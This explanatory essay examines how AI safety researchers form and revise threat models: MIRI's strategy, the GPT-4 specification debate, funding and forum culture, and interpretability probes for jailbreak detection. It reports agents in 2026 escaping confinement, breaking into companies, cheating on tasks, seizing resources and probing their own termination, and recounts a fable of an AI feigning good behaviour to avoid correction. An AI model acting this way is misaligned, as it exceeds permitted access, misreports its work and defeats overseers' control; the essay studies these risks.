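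MIRI cited outside events as reasons for this change. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and made it seem more plausible that AGI would need few or no new algorithmic ideas. Yudkowsky's article in TIME magazine calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs had the site's highest traffic for a week, and many readers with no background in AI reacted sensibly. The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spoke up about the danger. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum by asking the participants, including Bourgon, for their probability of doom. MIRI wrote that it would not have predicted this at the start of the year.

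MIRI changed part of its threat model as well as its plan. It still feared the same systems and expected the same route to disaster. But some staff came to expect the disaster sooner, and MIRI now looked to a halt enforced by governments, rather than a technical discovery, to prevent it.

Web traffic and senators' questions are good evidence that people will listen to a warning, but much weaker evidence that governments will act on it. MIRI acknowledged that its policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but considered them less unlikely than every other plan it knew of. To choose among bad options, MIRI only needed to rank them, and the events of 2023 plausibly changed the ranking. By autumn 2026, MIRI could point to calls for a possible slowdown from heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees, though no halt had followed.

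These events were about politics and timing, and MIRI used them to judge those questions. They had little bearing on whether a superhuman AI would kill everyone.

### The staff poll and a published dissent

In autumn 2023 MIRI asked most of its researchers how long it would be until AGI. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6. Most answers were under ten years, but a single answer of 52 pulled up the mean. Bourgon summarized the results as showing that AGI might well be only a few years away and no longer seemed likely to be 30 or more years away. MIRI published no earlier figures for comparison, so the poll shows what its researchers believed after GPT-4 but not how much GPT-4 had changed their minds. In *The Problem*, a later statement of its whole case, MIRI was not willing to rule out superhuman AI within a year or two, and said it would be "moderately surprised" if it were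 still two decades off.

Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, dissented from the new strategy in a footnote to the update. She accepted a short push on communications and policy but thought MIRI's advantage in the longer run was in research, and wanted it to hire more people to do experiments. She would have aimed technical arguments at government scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers in the laboratories, whereas MIRI planned to put philosophical arguments to the public. She also expected more from persuading the laboratories than from regulation in the next one to three years, and thought someone urgently needed to work out how regulators could measure whether an AI system is safe.

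In the footnote, Thiergart disagreed with the plan but did not dispute the danger. Another disagreement in the update's notes was also about the plan rather than the danger. Soares and Yudkowsky hold that people should not attempt technical alignment at all at their present level of intelligence. They would rather enhance human minds first and leave the problem to those enhanced people. Other staff had more hope for alignment research.

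MIRI had said in the update that it was expanding its research team. By December 2025, MIRI (2025) listed two teams working to stop the race to superintelligence, one for communications and one for governance. The governance team does research, so Thiergart got part of what she asked for. According to MIRI's timeline, it began a technical AI governance programme in 2024, and in 2025 it set out an agenda for an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous AI projects, and drafted an international agreement. But all this work is meant to support a halt. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports that a halt was the only scenario the team compared that did not carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

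Frequent changes of plan make an organization hard to judge by its results. In an online discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, someone replying on MIRI's behalf admitted that its past was a poor guide because it intended to try things unlike anything it had done before. They made an exception for the book MIRI had just published, which they said showed it could do something new.

### What the older texts called hard

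The longest public argument about MIRI's threat model began in 2023, when Barnett claimed that GPT-4 should have made MIRI's researchers more hopeful. In much of the exchange that followed, the participants misunderstood each other because an AI developer might want three different things: an AI with accurate beliefs about what people value, a usable way to judge outcomes, or an AI whose own goals match what people value. A programmer could query the second, and it would distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does.

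Barnett agreed that MIRI had never doubted that an AI could understand human values, and that GPT-4 left open how to make an AI care about them. But he argued that MIRI had thought it would be difficult to build a judge that answers questions about human values when asked, and that GPT-4 came close to being one. Such a judge requires more than understanding, because an AI that understands human values might still lie about them or stay silent.

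Several old MIRI texts support Barnett. In an essay on the hidden complexity of wishes, Yudkowsky imagined someone who wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building, and a genie that flings her out of it. The wish went wrong because it left out most of what the person cared about, and a safe wish would have to contain every judgment that person would make. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the example of Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this fairly realistic as fiction about AI goes, and the first difficulty he named was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey wanted. The best text for Barnett's case is a reference page on the alignment problem, which describes an ideal function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value to humans. According to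 the page, such a function would probably solve the whole problem, because a superintelligence would be good at working out the facts, but as of 2017 every formal proposal for a function that could arrive at human values had quickly failed.

Other texts support Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger, a colleague who wrote the most detailed reply. Soares opens his 2016 paper on value learning by warning that a machine smart enough to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. Barnett had quoted the paper's line about how hard it would be to extract preferences safely from a model of a human. In context, that line is about finding the preferences in an AI's model of a person and making them the AI's own goal, in a way that survives changes in how the AI thinks. In the paper's example, programmers want an AI to make diamonds, so they tie its goal to the part of its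 world-model that stands for carbon atoms. The AI then learns nuclear physics and starts to think in terms of protons, neutrons and electrons. If nothing in the new model matches the old "carbon atom", the goal no longer refers to anything, even though the AI understands diamonds better than before.

Both sides cited a 2016 talk in which Yudkowsky told a fable about an AI built to produce smiles. It works well until it gets smarter and asks whether it can inject people with heroin. The programmers forbid drugs. When the AI gets smarter again, it realizes that it could make people's brains produce their own opiates, but that the programmers would object and would change its goal if they found out. So it behaves reassuringly and waits. This later part of the fable is about an AI that knows exactly what people want and doesn't care, though the part up to the heroin, read alone, seems to be about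 a badly written objective, which is Barnett's subject.

The texts alone support both MIRI's claim that it never expected a powerful AI to misunderstand people and Barnett's claim that MIRI also described the judge as hard to build. Bensinger conceded some of this. He said that since 2014 MIRI had confusingly used the term "value specification" to mean whatever remains of the alignment problem once someone can make an AI reliably maximize diamonds. He added that MIRI had thought of this remainder as smallish but nontrivial. He also granted that an old essay of his, often cited for the slogan that the genie knows but doesn't care, made some points that now look false or confusingly written.

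### How far GPT-4 should have moved MIRI

Whether GPT-4 should have changed MIRI's mind by only a "smallish" amount depends on how much of the old pessimism came from specification. Suppose a good outcome needs both a usable judge of values, with probability *s*, and a way to make the AI care, with probability *c*. If these are independent, a good outcome has probability *s* × *c*. Now suppose, generously to Barnett, that GPT-4 proves a usable judge is available. That observation was certain given a good outcome and had probability *s*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *sc*) given a bad one, so this expression is also the likelihood ratio for disaster. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

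| | Caring was the main obstacle | Specification was the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a usable judge (*s*) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of making the AI care (*c*) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Probability of disaster before GPT-4 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Probability of disaster after GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Two people who agreed in 2016 on a 95% chance of disaster could have seen the same model, each reasoned consistently, and ended up 40 percentage points apart. Bensinger's account puts MIRI in the first column or to the left of it, and the texts as a whole fit that placement better than they fit the second column. Even in the first column, the odds of a good outcome roughly double, which is a real update but too small to notice in MIRI's public statements.

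MIRI's side also denied that GPT-4 provides anything useful. They argued that a programmer could always have asked a human what is good, using a very short program that dials a random telephone number and puts the question to whoever answers. Barnett's supporters replied that a stranger on the telephone is slow, doesn't know the context and can't check every decision a machine makes, whereas a language model could be part of the machine. Yudkowsky also objected that the goals he would want in a first superintelligence, such as accepting correction and having little effect on the world, aren't human values, so he doubted that a model could learn them from human writing. Another participant pointed out that humans do write about these ideas.

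Yudkowsky said he had updated hugely against success because AI had come out of deep learning, which is so opaque. He had updated slightly in favour because language models might end up at the center of AI, and people might be able to read an AI that has to think in sentences. MIRI had already started a project on this, called Visible Thoughts. In its 2017 research programme, MIRI was trying to get away from gradient descent and toward transparent thinking, so it was treating opacity as a central problem years before GPT-4. This counts against any suspicion that the first update was an excuse for ignoring the second.

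MIRI's position is weaker on the order in which AI gained its abilities. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues admitted that neither of them had predicted language skills like GPT-4's so early, before AI could match people at science in general. A participant in the debate found an old exchange in which Yudkowsky agreed that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. MIRI's side replied that people may call this a failed prediction, but that it had nothing to do with how hard alignment is.

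If AI comes to understand people only in the last weeks before it surpasses them, nobody has time to use that understanding for safety. Barnett guessed that this was part of why MIRI had thought specification so hard. But researchers have had capable language models to work with for years. MIRI concluded from this surprise that AGI might need few further discoveries and could be near. It could also have concluded that abilities arrive more gradually and in a more convenient order than it had supposed. That would make a good outcome more likely, and Yudkowsky's "small update" seems to allow too little for it. He had said in 2021 that any hope would have to come from something that violated his model.

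### MIRI's case for keeping the argument

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares set out the argument for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. A year later, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviewed what had happened since.

Coding agents had become able to program for hours without help. By March 2026 Anthropic had a model, Mythos, with the hacking ability of a nation-state, and in April the company announced a project to prevent a cybersecurity crisis. Agents at OpenAI started escaping their confinement in May, and by July they were breaking into other companies, including Hugging Face. Over the summer, large groups of agents coordinated to cheat on their tasks, acquired resources and internet access, and investigated what would happen to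 them when their runs ended.

Some of this matches what MIRI had been predicting. In the 2017 talk, Soares quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who reasoned that any sufficiently capable system will try to stay in existence and acquire resources, because both help with whatever task it has. The agents of 2026 sought internet access because it was useful for their task, and nobody had to give them a desire for it. Russell's reasoning predicted this kind of behaviour long before any system could show it, which is the best evidence that MIRI was right to keep its argument in 2023, when chatbots were well behaved.

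How strongly the break-ins support MIRI's view depends on how likely they would be if that view were wrong. Suppose current training mostly works, but teaches agents to cheat when a test rewards cheating. Some break-ins by capable agents would then also be fairly likely. If they are twice as likely on MIRI's view, someone who gave that view a 50% chance should raise that to 67%, which is a substantial change but still far from the near-certainty in the book's title.

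The lack of a catastrophe so far doesn't count for much against MIRI either, because it never predicted one from systems like these. Bourgon told the senators that present-day AI was not an existential threat. He was also hopeful that alignment could be solved in principle, given a very large effort that might take generations. MIRI's claim is about what happens if people build smarter-than-human machines before finishing that work.

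### Whether anything could count against it

Critics of the book mostly complain that it states its argument in a way that no evidence could count against, not that its conclusion is false. Clara Collier observes in her Asterisk review, *More Was Possible*, that the first two thirds of the book tell roughly the story that Yudkowsky's circle was telling on blogs and mailing lists between 2005 and 2008. One would expect twenty years of AI development to have made that story more specific, though its age alone is no objection.

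In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that stories of AI doom are unfalsifiable. They published the essay on the website of their company, Mechanize, and they have a stake in the dispute because critics tell them the company's work will destroy the world. They found it hard to decide which argument to answer because the AI safety community has no standard statement of its case, and they chose the book because Yudkowsky is the community's central figure.

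The difficulty comes from one step in the argument, that people can notice and correct their mistakes before AI is able to take over, but not afterwards. A method that has always worked before that point therefore has to work the first time it is used after it, under conditions nobody has been able to test. In the discussion under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one commenter accepts that the two periods differ but denies that much follows from this, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Whether a difference in conditions matters depends on the machine and on the difference, and an argument without details of either can't show that the risk of failure is high.

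This seems right, and it affects how MIRI can use the events of 2026. If nothing observed before the dangerous period is strong evidence about that period, then GPT-4's good behaviour and the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere are both very weak evidence. If the break-ins do count, then so does every case in which an agent could have misbehaved and didn't. MIRI can still give the break-ins more weight by arguing that a deceptive system would behave well too, but then it has to say how likely good behaviour is if its argument is wrong.

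Forecasters can check one part of the argument by watching how quickly AI advances past human level. A commenter on *The Problem* thought that MIRI's overall view relies on AI going very quickly from human level to far beyond it, and asked whether three years of working with near-human AI would change the conclusion. The commenter thought such a period would make it much harder to predict whether a takeover would happen.

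People on both sides have tried to name other observations in advance. One sympathizer with MIRI said in the 2023 dispute that a language model nobody could trick into breaking its rules, without extra filters on its inputs or outputs, would be a reason to update. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) proposed that people should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels basically the same as it did in mid-2025. Valentine compared talk of AI danger to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever, and admitted to having no precise definition of "basically the same". Few people would say that it still feels like 2025 after the year that Yudkowsky and colleagues describe, so MIRI's argument will probably pass this test without having been examined.

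MIRI has accepted, at least informally, that its credibility should depend on whether alignment proves as hard as it has said. After its 2024 update, one reader worried that if alignment seemed to go well over the next few years, MIRI would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. Another replied that if real progress turned out to be easier than MIRI had said, people should trust it less on other subjects too. A MIRI staff member agreed, and added that without the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time, he would be much less keen on government intervention.

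MIRI would change its mind if a core assumption failed, but that failure would be hard to recognize because, as the first reader also pointed out, most people couldn't tell real progress from fake. An AI that behaved well in every test could be a success or could be like the smile-maker in Yudkowsky's fable, and telling which would require a way to read its goals from its internal workings. Critics in the 2023 dispute made the same point against MIRI. They argued that anyone who was sure GPT-4 only predicted human preferences, without having them itself, was also claiming to know something about its internal workings that nobody had yet measured.

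## How funding, forums and training keep assumptions in place

A few people at MIRI worked out the central argument themselves and could explain why they still believed it. Many others in AI safety first picked up their assumptions from a reading group, a forum or someone they admired. An assumption that spreads this way can persist even when the people who hold it have doubts. Suppose half the researchers in an office privately doubt that AI will ever try to seize power, but all of them write grant applications about preventing it because funders pay for that work. A newcomer who reads the applications won't learn about those doubts.

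Safety researchers hold opinions they don't publish. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them for *Big Picture AI Safety*, a project of the research group FAR.AI, partly because many of their views existed only "in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations".

### An outside study of the community

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied how the AI safety community sustains itself. An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a group decides what it knows. The researchers began in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, and the people and projects it funded. They then examined four activities through which the community forms and spreads its ideas: online community-building (forums and career advice), forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

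They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one community with shared values and methods. These groups had formed around effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously) and the study of existential risk. Recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other, because a student who joins after reading the community's work may, a few years later, write the papers that new students read. The paper opens with an imagined undergraduate who joins a student club, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading forum papers on how to make them safer.

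Ahmed is not a neutral observer of the field, which she described in a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, as work that many researchers consider pseudo-scientific. Starting from one funder's grants also makes the community look more uniform than starting from, say, Google's safety staff would. And a study of how ideas spread can't show how often people later drop them.

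Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, took up the study's concern about uniformity and called the danger "epistemic monoculture". Navaie worries that a close-knit group relies so heavily on trust and reputation that outsiders can't check its claims, and proposes a code of eight duties for researchers. Among other things, they would register their plans in advance, report failures, and get an independent team to try to disprove any major safety claim. Funders would set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets to pay for these attempts.

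Navaie also checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. Navaie scored all ten alone, and with so small a sample, the true share of papers with outside checks could be as high as 28%. In a second sample, of eight influential papers, Navaie describes independent verification as near zero, but the paper's scores for it average about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 2. Even replicating every result would do little for threat models, because repeated experiments can confirm that a training method works as advertised even if it guards against the wrong danger.

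### Who pays

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of a career-advice charity, estimated in December 2024 that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures gives mainly on the advice of Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The estimate leaves out governments and the AI companies' own safety teams, so a smaller share of all safety work depends on Good Ventures.

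Funders choose proposals that their staff see as reducing a risk the staff already believe in. An applicant who disagrees with a funder about the risk has to persuade the funder before it will consider the project. This would matter less if there were ten funders of equal size, because the applicant could apply to the other nine.

A dominant funder may weaken old assumptions rather than preserve them. One critic on a community forum claimed that MIRI, which has changed its central argument least, could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy. Richard Ngo, the former OpenAI researcher who proposed thinking about "misaligned coalitions", said in the discussion under his retrospective *What just happened?* (2026) that the number of funders mattered less to him than Open Philanthropy's strong agenda, which conflicted with that of the field's founders. If he is right, the money helped to push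 people away from the original assumptions. When a funder of this size changes its mind, many organizations have to change their plans within a year or two, whether or not the evidence has convinced them.

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 is a rough test of how much the community's ideas depend on a particular donor. FTX's Future Fund had made large grants across the community before it shut down. Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong" afterwards. But other donors with much the same outlook remained, so nobody has seen what would happen to these ideas without any funding.

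Philanthropic money also shapes what outsiders hear. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed pointed to fellowships that place journalists in major newsrooms, and said about a fifth of *TIME*'s recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI came from the safety field. Safety researchers who see their concerns in the news may take the coverage as independent confirmation, even when their own donors helped pay for it.

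### Forums, forecasts and prizes

Safety researchers post much of their work on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, without peer review, and others build on it within days. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual world, researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's drawbacks and perhaps lost some of its strengths. A forum post mostly has to interest people who already share its premises, whereas an academic paper has to get past reviewers who may not. Navaie cites Williams, a critic of the forums, who warned in 2025 that conformity of style and deference to high-status members could suppress ideas that depart from the prevailing view.

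The forums do reward some criticism of their own leading figures. In the most upvoted comment under Ngo's retrospective, Wei Dai, a longtime participant, attacked MIRI's judgment. Ngo later complained that the comment had reached the top though it hardly engaged with what he had written. Readers evidently don't punish attacks on MIRI, at least in 2026 and from someone they know. A stranger may fare differently. When a LessWrong user posted the study by Ahmed and colleagues, one reader replied that the introduction was hard to read and had no clear takeaway, and the conversation turned to how to format abstracts.

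Forecasting and prize competitions narrow the discussion in another way, because participants have to answer a question or solve a problem that someone else has set. A forecaster asked what year AGI will arrive can answer 2030 or 2090, but can't answer that AGI is too vague an idea to have a date. Forecasts and prize entries can still change minds about the question being asked. A surprising forecast may persuade people that the danger is closer than they thought, without changing what kind of danger they expect.

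### How newcomers learn what to worry about

Ahmed's team noticed that recruits came mostly from computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics and physics, with some from philosophy. Many had read the same books, including *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) summarizes a stronger criticism from critics in the AI ethics community, who study harms such as discrimination by existing systems. They say alignment researchers are mainly highly educated white men from fairly affluent, secular backgrounds who can't see the urgency of problems that people like them don't face.

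Reading lists don't force newcomers to agree, but some find the arguments confusing and believe the conclusions anyway, according to *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post adds that people may do useful work without being able to explain for themselves why AI safety matters, which is a reason not to worry about this. That reason applies to an engineer who builds a monitoring tool, but less to whoever has to decide five years later whether the tool still guards against a real threat.

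*How avoiding drastic career changes could support EA* grants that organizations can get people into valuable jobs quickly without having them work through the reasoning, but warns that in the longer run a community of such people will find it harder to stay effective as the world changes. Someone who took up a research problem on a career adviser's recommendation has no way of noticing when the reason for the recommendation no longer holds. Both posts rest on their writers' impressions, and neither indicates how many newcomers are like this.

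People with long careers behind them could bring different ideas about what goes wrong and why, but they find it hard to enter AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience, in fields such as law, policy and operations, called the move the most complicated transition of their careers. Some of the difficulty comes from the subject itself. Another forum post, *AI safety undervalues founders*, argues that people in the field admire original research by lone individuals and that career programmes mostly feature researchers, so people who are good at building organizations get less encouragement.

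It is sensible for beginners to defer to experts, since nobody can check every argument alone, but they become overconfident when they count borrowed opinions as independent ones. Say a student gives a threat model a 50% chance of being true, then learns that 20 researchers accept it. Each researcher is 1.5 times as likely to accept it if it is true as if it is false. If all 20 reached their views separately, the student's odds should rise by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, which makes the threat model almost certain. If 18 of them trusted the other two, the odds should rise by a factor of only 1.5², or 2.25, which gives a probability of 69%. The student usually can't tell how the researchers reached their views, and many of the researchers may not remember.

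### What insiders think went wrong

Several people within the field think it has strayed from its purpose, and they disagree about why. In December 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth published a "postmortem" of the field that compared its researchers to the drunk in the old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. In his account, researchers arrive intending to work on the hard part of alignment, get nowhere, and move to problems they can make progress on. Those who do make progress publish papers, win grants and teach the next group. Over time, the field comes to consist mostly of people working on easier problems, although nobody decided to abandon the hard ones.

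Two of McLean's interviewees thought researchers should concentrate on the possibility that human-level AI will resemble current language models, regardless of how likely that is, because language models are available to study and the alternatives aren't. They compared it to worrying about a truck heading straight for you even though heart disease kills more people. There is also some evidence that researchers favor what is easy to measure. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 94% of those on AI safety relied on automated metrics. This fits Wentworth's account, but the conferences were mostly in machine learning, where almost everyone uses such metrics.

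Ngo puts more of the blame on outside money, prestige and power. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes his list of mistakes, which includes trusting Anthropic too much, as people had earlier trusted OpenAI. Another is giving up clear thinking about politics to conform, much as people had earlier given up clear thinking about AGI to fit in with mainstream machine learning. He also describes an error he calls "jumping down the slippery slope", in which someone decides that an outcome is inevitable, concludes that contributing to it does no harm, and ends up as one of the main forces bringing it about. In his follow-up post, *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, he argues that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic turned "alignment research" toward making AI more capable. He doesn't claim to know that this was bad for the world, but he argues that people who keep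 producing the opposite of what they intend shouldn't have great power.

Wei Dai thinks this is too lenient on the early community. Dai argues that people in general are very bad at strategy and philosophy, and that MIRI was no exception. For years it planned to have a small team, with perhaps a single philosopher, build a self-improving AI that would be friendly to humanity, and most people on LessWrong supported the plan. Ngo replied that MIRI's plan at least failed gracefully, because its first step was to understand how minds work before building one. He also thought Dai's case came close to an argument for doubting everything. Dai answered that a general distrust of human judgment had only suggested where to look for mistakes, and that the particular mistakes were real.

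MIRI's history allows a rough comparison of the three explanations. MIRI kept its distance from academic machine learning and chose the hardest version of the problem, so it should have been fairly safe from the outside pressures that Ngo describes and the drift that Wentworth describes. Yet it began by assuming that smarter machines would be kinder, and its big 2017 research project largely failed. That first error supports Dai's explanation. The failed project is weaker support, because a sound plan can fail when the problem is hard enough. Another participant in the discussion of Ngo's post suggested that nobody may have blundered, because making AI more capable was much easier than aligning it and any warning about AGI was bound to inspire somebody to race to build it.

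Wentworth and Ngo complain that the field moved too far from the problems its founders worked on, while Ahmed and colleagues describe ideas that perpetuate themselves. Both can be true, because an organization can keep its threat model while its research agenda changes. Researchers disagree about whether the move was a mistake. One commenter told Ngo that events had vindicated the people who expected AGI to come from existing methods, and that they had predicted better than anyone else. Ngo agreed that they were right about how AGI would come, but not that this justified the research strategy they had based on that expectation. Another researcher objected to Ngo's low opinion of practical safety work, arguing that methods such as watching a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble might well prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure beforehand.

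### How much people disagree

McLean expected most interviewees to give the standard view but found more opposition to it than expected. Seven of the 17 accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried less about a takeover than about extreme inequality, the collapse of institutions or people gradually losing influence. Seven thought the first human-level AI would be much like current language models, and four thought it would be quite different. When McLean asked what mistakes the community had made, answers included being too insular and not thinking independently enough.

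McLean picked people partly for the diversity of their opinions and asked them to set aside what others thought, so these numbers include disagreement that deference would normally hide. The sample also makes agreement look higher in one respect, because everyone interviewed took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously and nobody from MIRI was available. The interviewees mostly agreed that a catastrophe could happen but disagreed about how.

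One interviewee, Daniel Filan, pointed out that many people had expected the first general AI to look like AlphaGo when AlphaGo was the big breakthrough, and that many of them now expected it to look like a language model. The field had revised a central assumption by following the most impressive system of the day, and Filan suspected that people were making the same mistake twice. People who defer to one another can revise their assumptions quickly and all in the same direction.

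*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) challenges the idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023, added papers by following citations, and narrowed nearly 2,800 results to 383. They sorted these into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, which includes work on whether an AI would let people correct it.

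The review of 383 papers is good evidence that engineers make AI safer in many ways without believing in doom. But it is poor evidence about the community that Ahmed and colleagues studied, because it left out the forums and counted a great deal of work by people outside that community. Safety research also looks much narrower when one puts research on the robustness of ordinary AI systems in its own category, as Silva did. Most of these papers would be just as useful if every existential threat model were wrong, so their variety is little evidence of whether anyone has revised one.

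### New threat models

The best evidence that people in the field can revise their assumptions is that they have adopted new ones. One is gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose control of their future without any AI rebelling, as companies, governments and cultures come to need them less and therefore serve them less. Some of McLean's interviewees were already worried about this in 2023 and early 2024, and Jan Kulveit and colleagues described it at length in January 2025. That April, Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research group Forethought argued that AI could let a handful of people seize a country, because they would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials.

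AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment both depart from the usual story of a misaligned AI that schemes against its makers. In an AI-enabled coup, the AI may do exactly what its user wants, so alignment in the narrow sense of obedience could make things worse. 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that Todd co-founded, now lists "AI-enabled power grabs" among its top problems to work on and gradual disempowerment among its emerging ones. Many newcomers turn to the charity for advice, and it has begun to teach them ideas that contradict part of what it taught before.

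These additions did not require anyone to give anything up, however. "Power-seeking AI systems" still comes first on the charity's list, just above power grabs. Adding a danger creates jobs and research problems, while removing one would imply that some people had spent years on the wrong thing. The new ideas also came from people the community already knew and concern civilization-scale harms. Racial discrimination by AI, by contrast, has received little attention in safety research. Silva found that only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race and that none made it a central topic. This is partly because researchers in AI ethics study discrimination, but it is also consistent with the critics' charge that the safety community decides early which harms count.

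On this evidence, funding, forums and training slow and steer the revision of threat models more than they suppress it. A new threat model can gain acceptance within a year or two if trusted people argue for it and the stakes are high enough. It is much harder to persuade people that an old danger isn't real or that a smaller harm matters more. Outright suppression would be difficult to detect because its effects would be projects nobody proposed and posts nobody wrote. A funder could learn something about it with little effort by using an anonymous survey to ask applicants which assumptions in their own proposals they doubt.

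## How interpretability teams moved away from explaining whole models

Researchers who spend years on one method develop skills, software and a reputation that lose value if the method turns out to be wrong. This can keep an organization on the same research agenda even if its funders and colleagues would let it change. Interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, is a useful case because teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic spent years on an ambitious version of it and then publicly changed course.

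The threat model behind interpretability work is that an AI might hide its aims and behave well in every test, like the smile-maker in Yudkowsky's fable. People would then have to examine its internal workings to discover those aims.

### The original goal and the main tool

In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues compared explaining a whole model to turning a compiled program back into source code that people can read. They hoped this would explain existing safety problems and perhaps reveal those of models nobody had built yet. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes at length the passage where they describe this hope.

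The first obstacle was that the parts of a network didn't seem to have separate functions. As a language model reads text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Each number corresponds to a neuron, and many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image model, for example, reacted to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts than neurons and so spreads each concept across many neurons.

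A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this packing. It rewrites an activation *x* as a much longer list *f* in which almost every entry is zero, then uses *f* to build a copy of the original, *x̂*. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in *f*)

The first term penalizes errors in the copy, the second penalizes using many entries, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers hoped that each entry, called a latent, would stand for one concept. DeepMind trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents for a single layer of Gemma 2 9B, one of its smaller models.

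Nobody knows which concepts a model really uses, so researchers had no correct list to check an autoencoder's latents against. They mostly measured how accurately the autoencoder reconstructed the model's activations with a given number of active latents. Those scores improved, but nobody could say how accurate the reconstructions needed to be.

The fact that many latents looked meaningful was only weak evidence that sparse autoencoders had found something real. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a similar problem in a 2009 study, in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got results that seemed to show it responding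 to human emotions.

### The autoencoder loses to a simpler method

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind published a test with a clearer standard of success. They reasoned that if autoencoders were ever going to reveal something as subtle as scheming, they should already do something useful that simpler tools couldn't. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including those with a "jailbreak", text meant to trick the model into complying. They compared autoencoders with a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples.

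They expected the autoencoder to do better on unfamiliar jailbreaks because a classifier that could use only a few latents, each standing for a concept such as violence, should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data. They trained both kinds of classifier on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that neither had seen.

The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A single autoencoder latent couldn't fit the training data. A combination of about 20 could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder also seemed to lose information, because a linear probe applied to its copies of the activations,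 rather than the originals, scored about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar ones.

The autoencoder did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. Only the harmless training prompts included questions, so a classifier could have got many answers right just by detecting question marks. Fixing this also helped the linear probe, so the comparison slightly understated the autoencoder's usefulness.

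In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested many more datasets and also found that simple methods did better on average. They could even find flaws in data about as well without an autoencoder. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being repeatedly fooled by promising results that disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative method. This discouraged them because they had wanted the autoencoders to do better.

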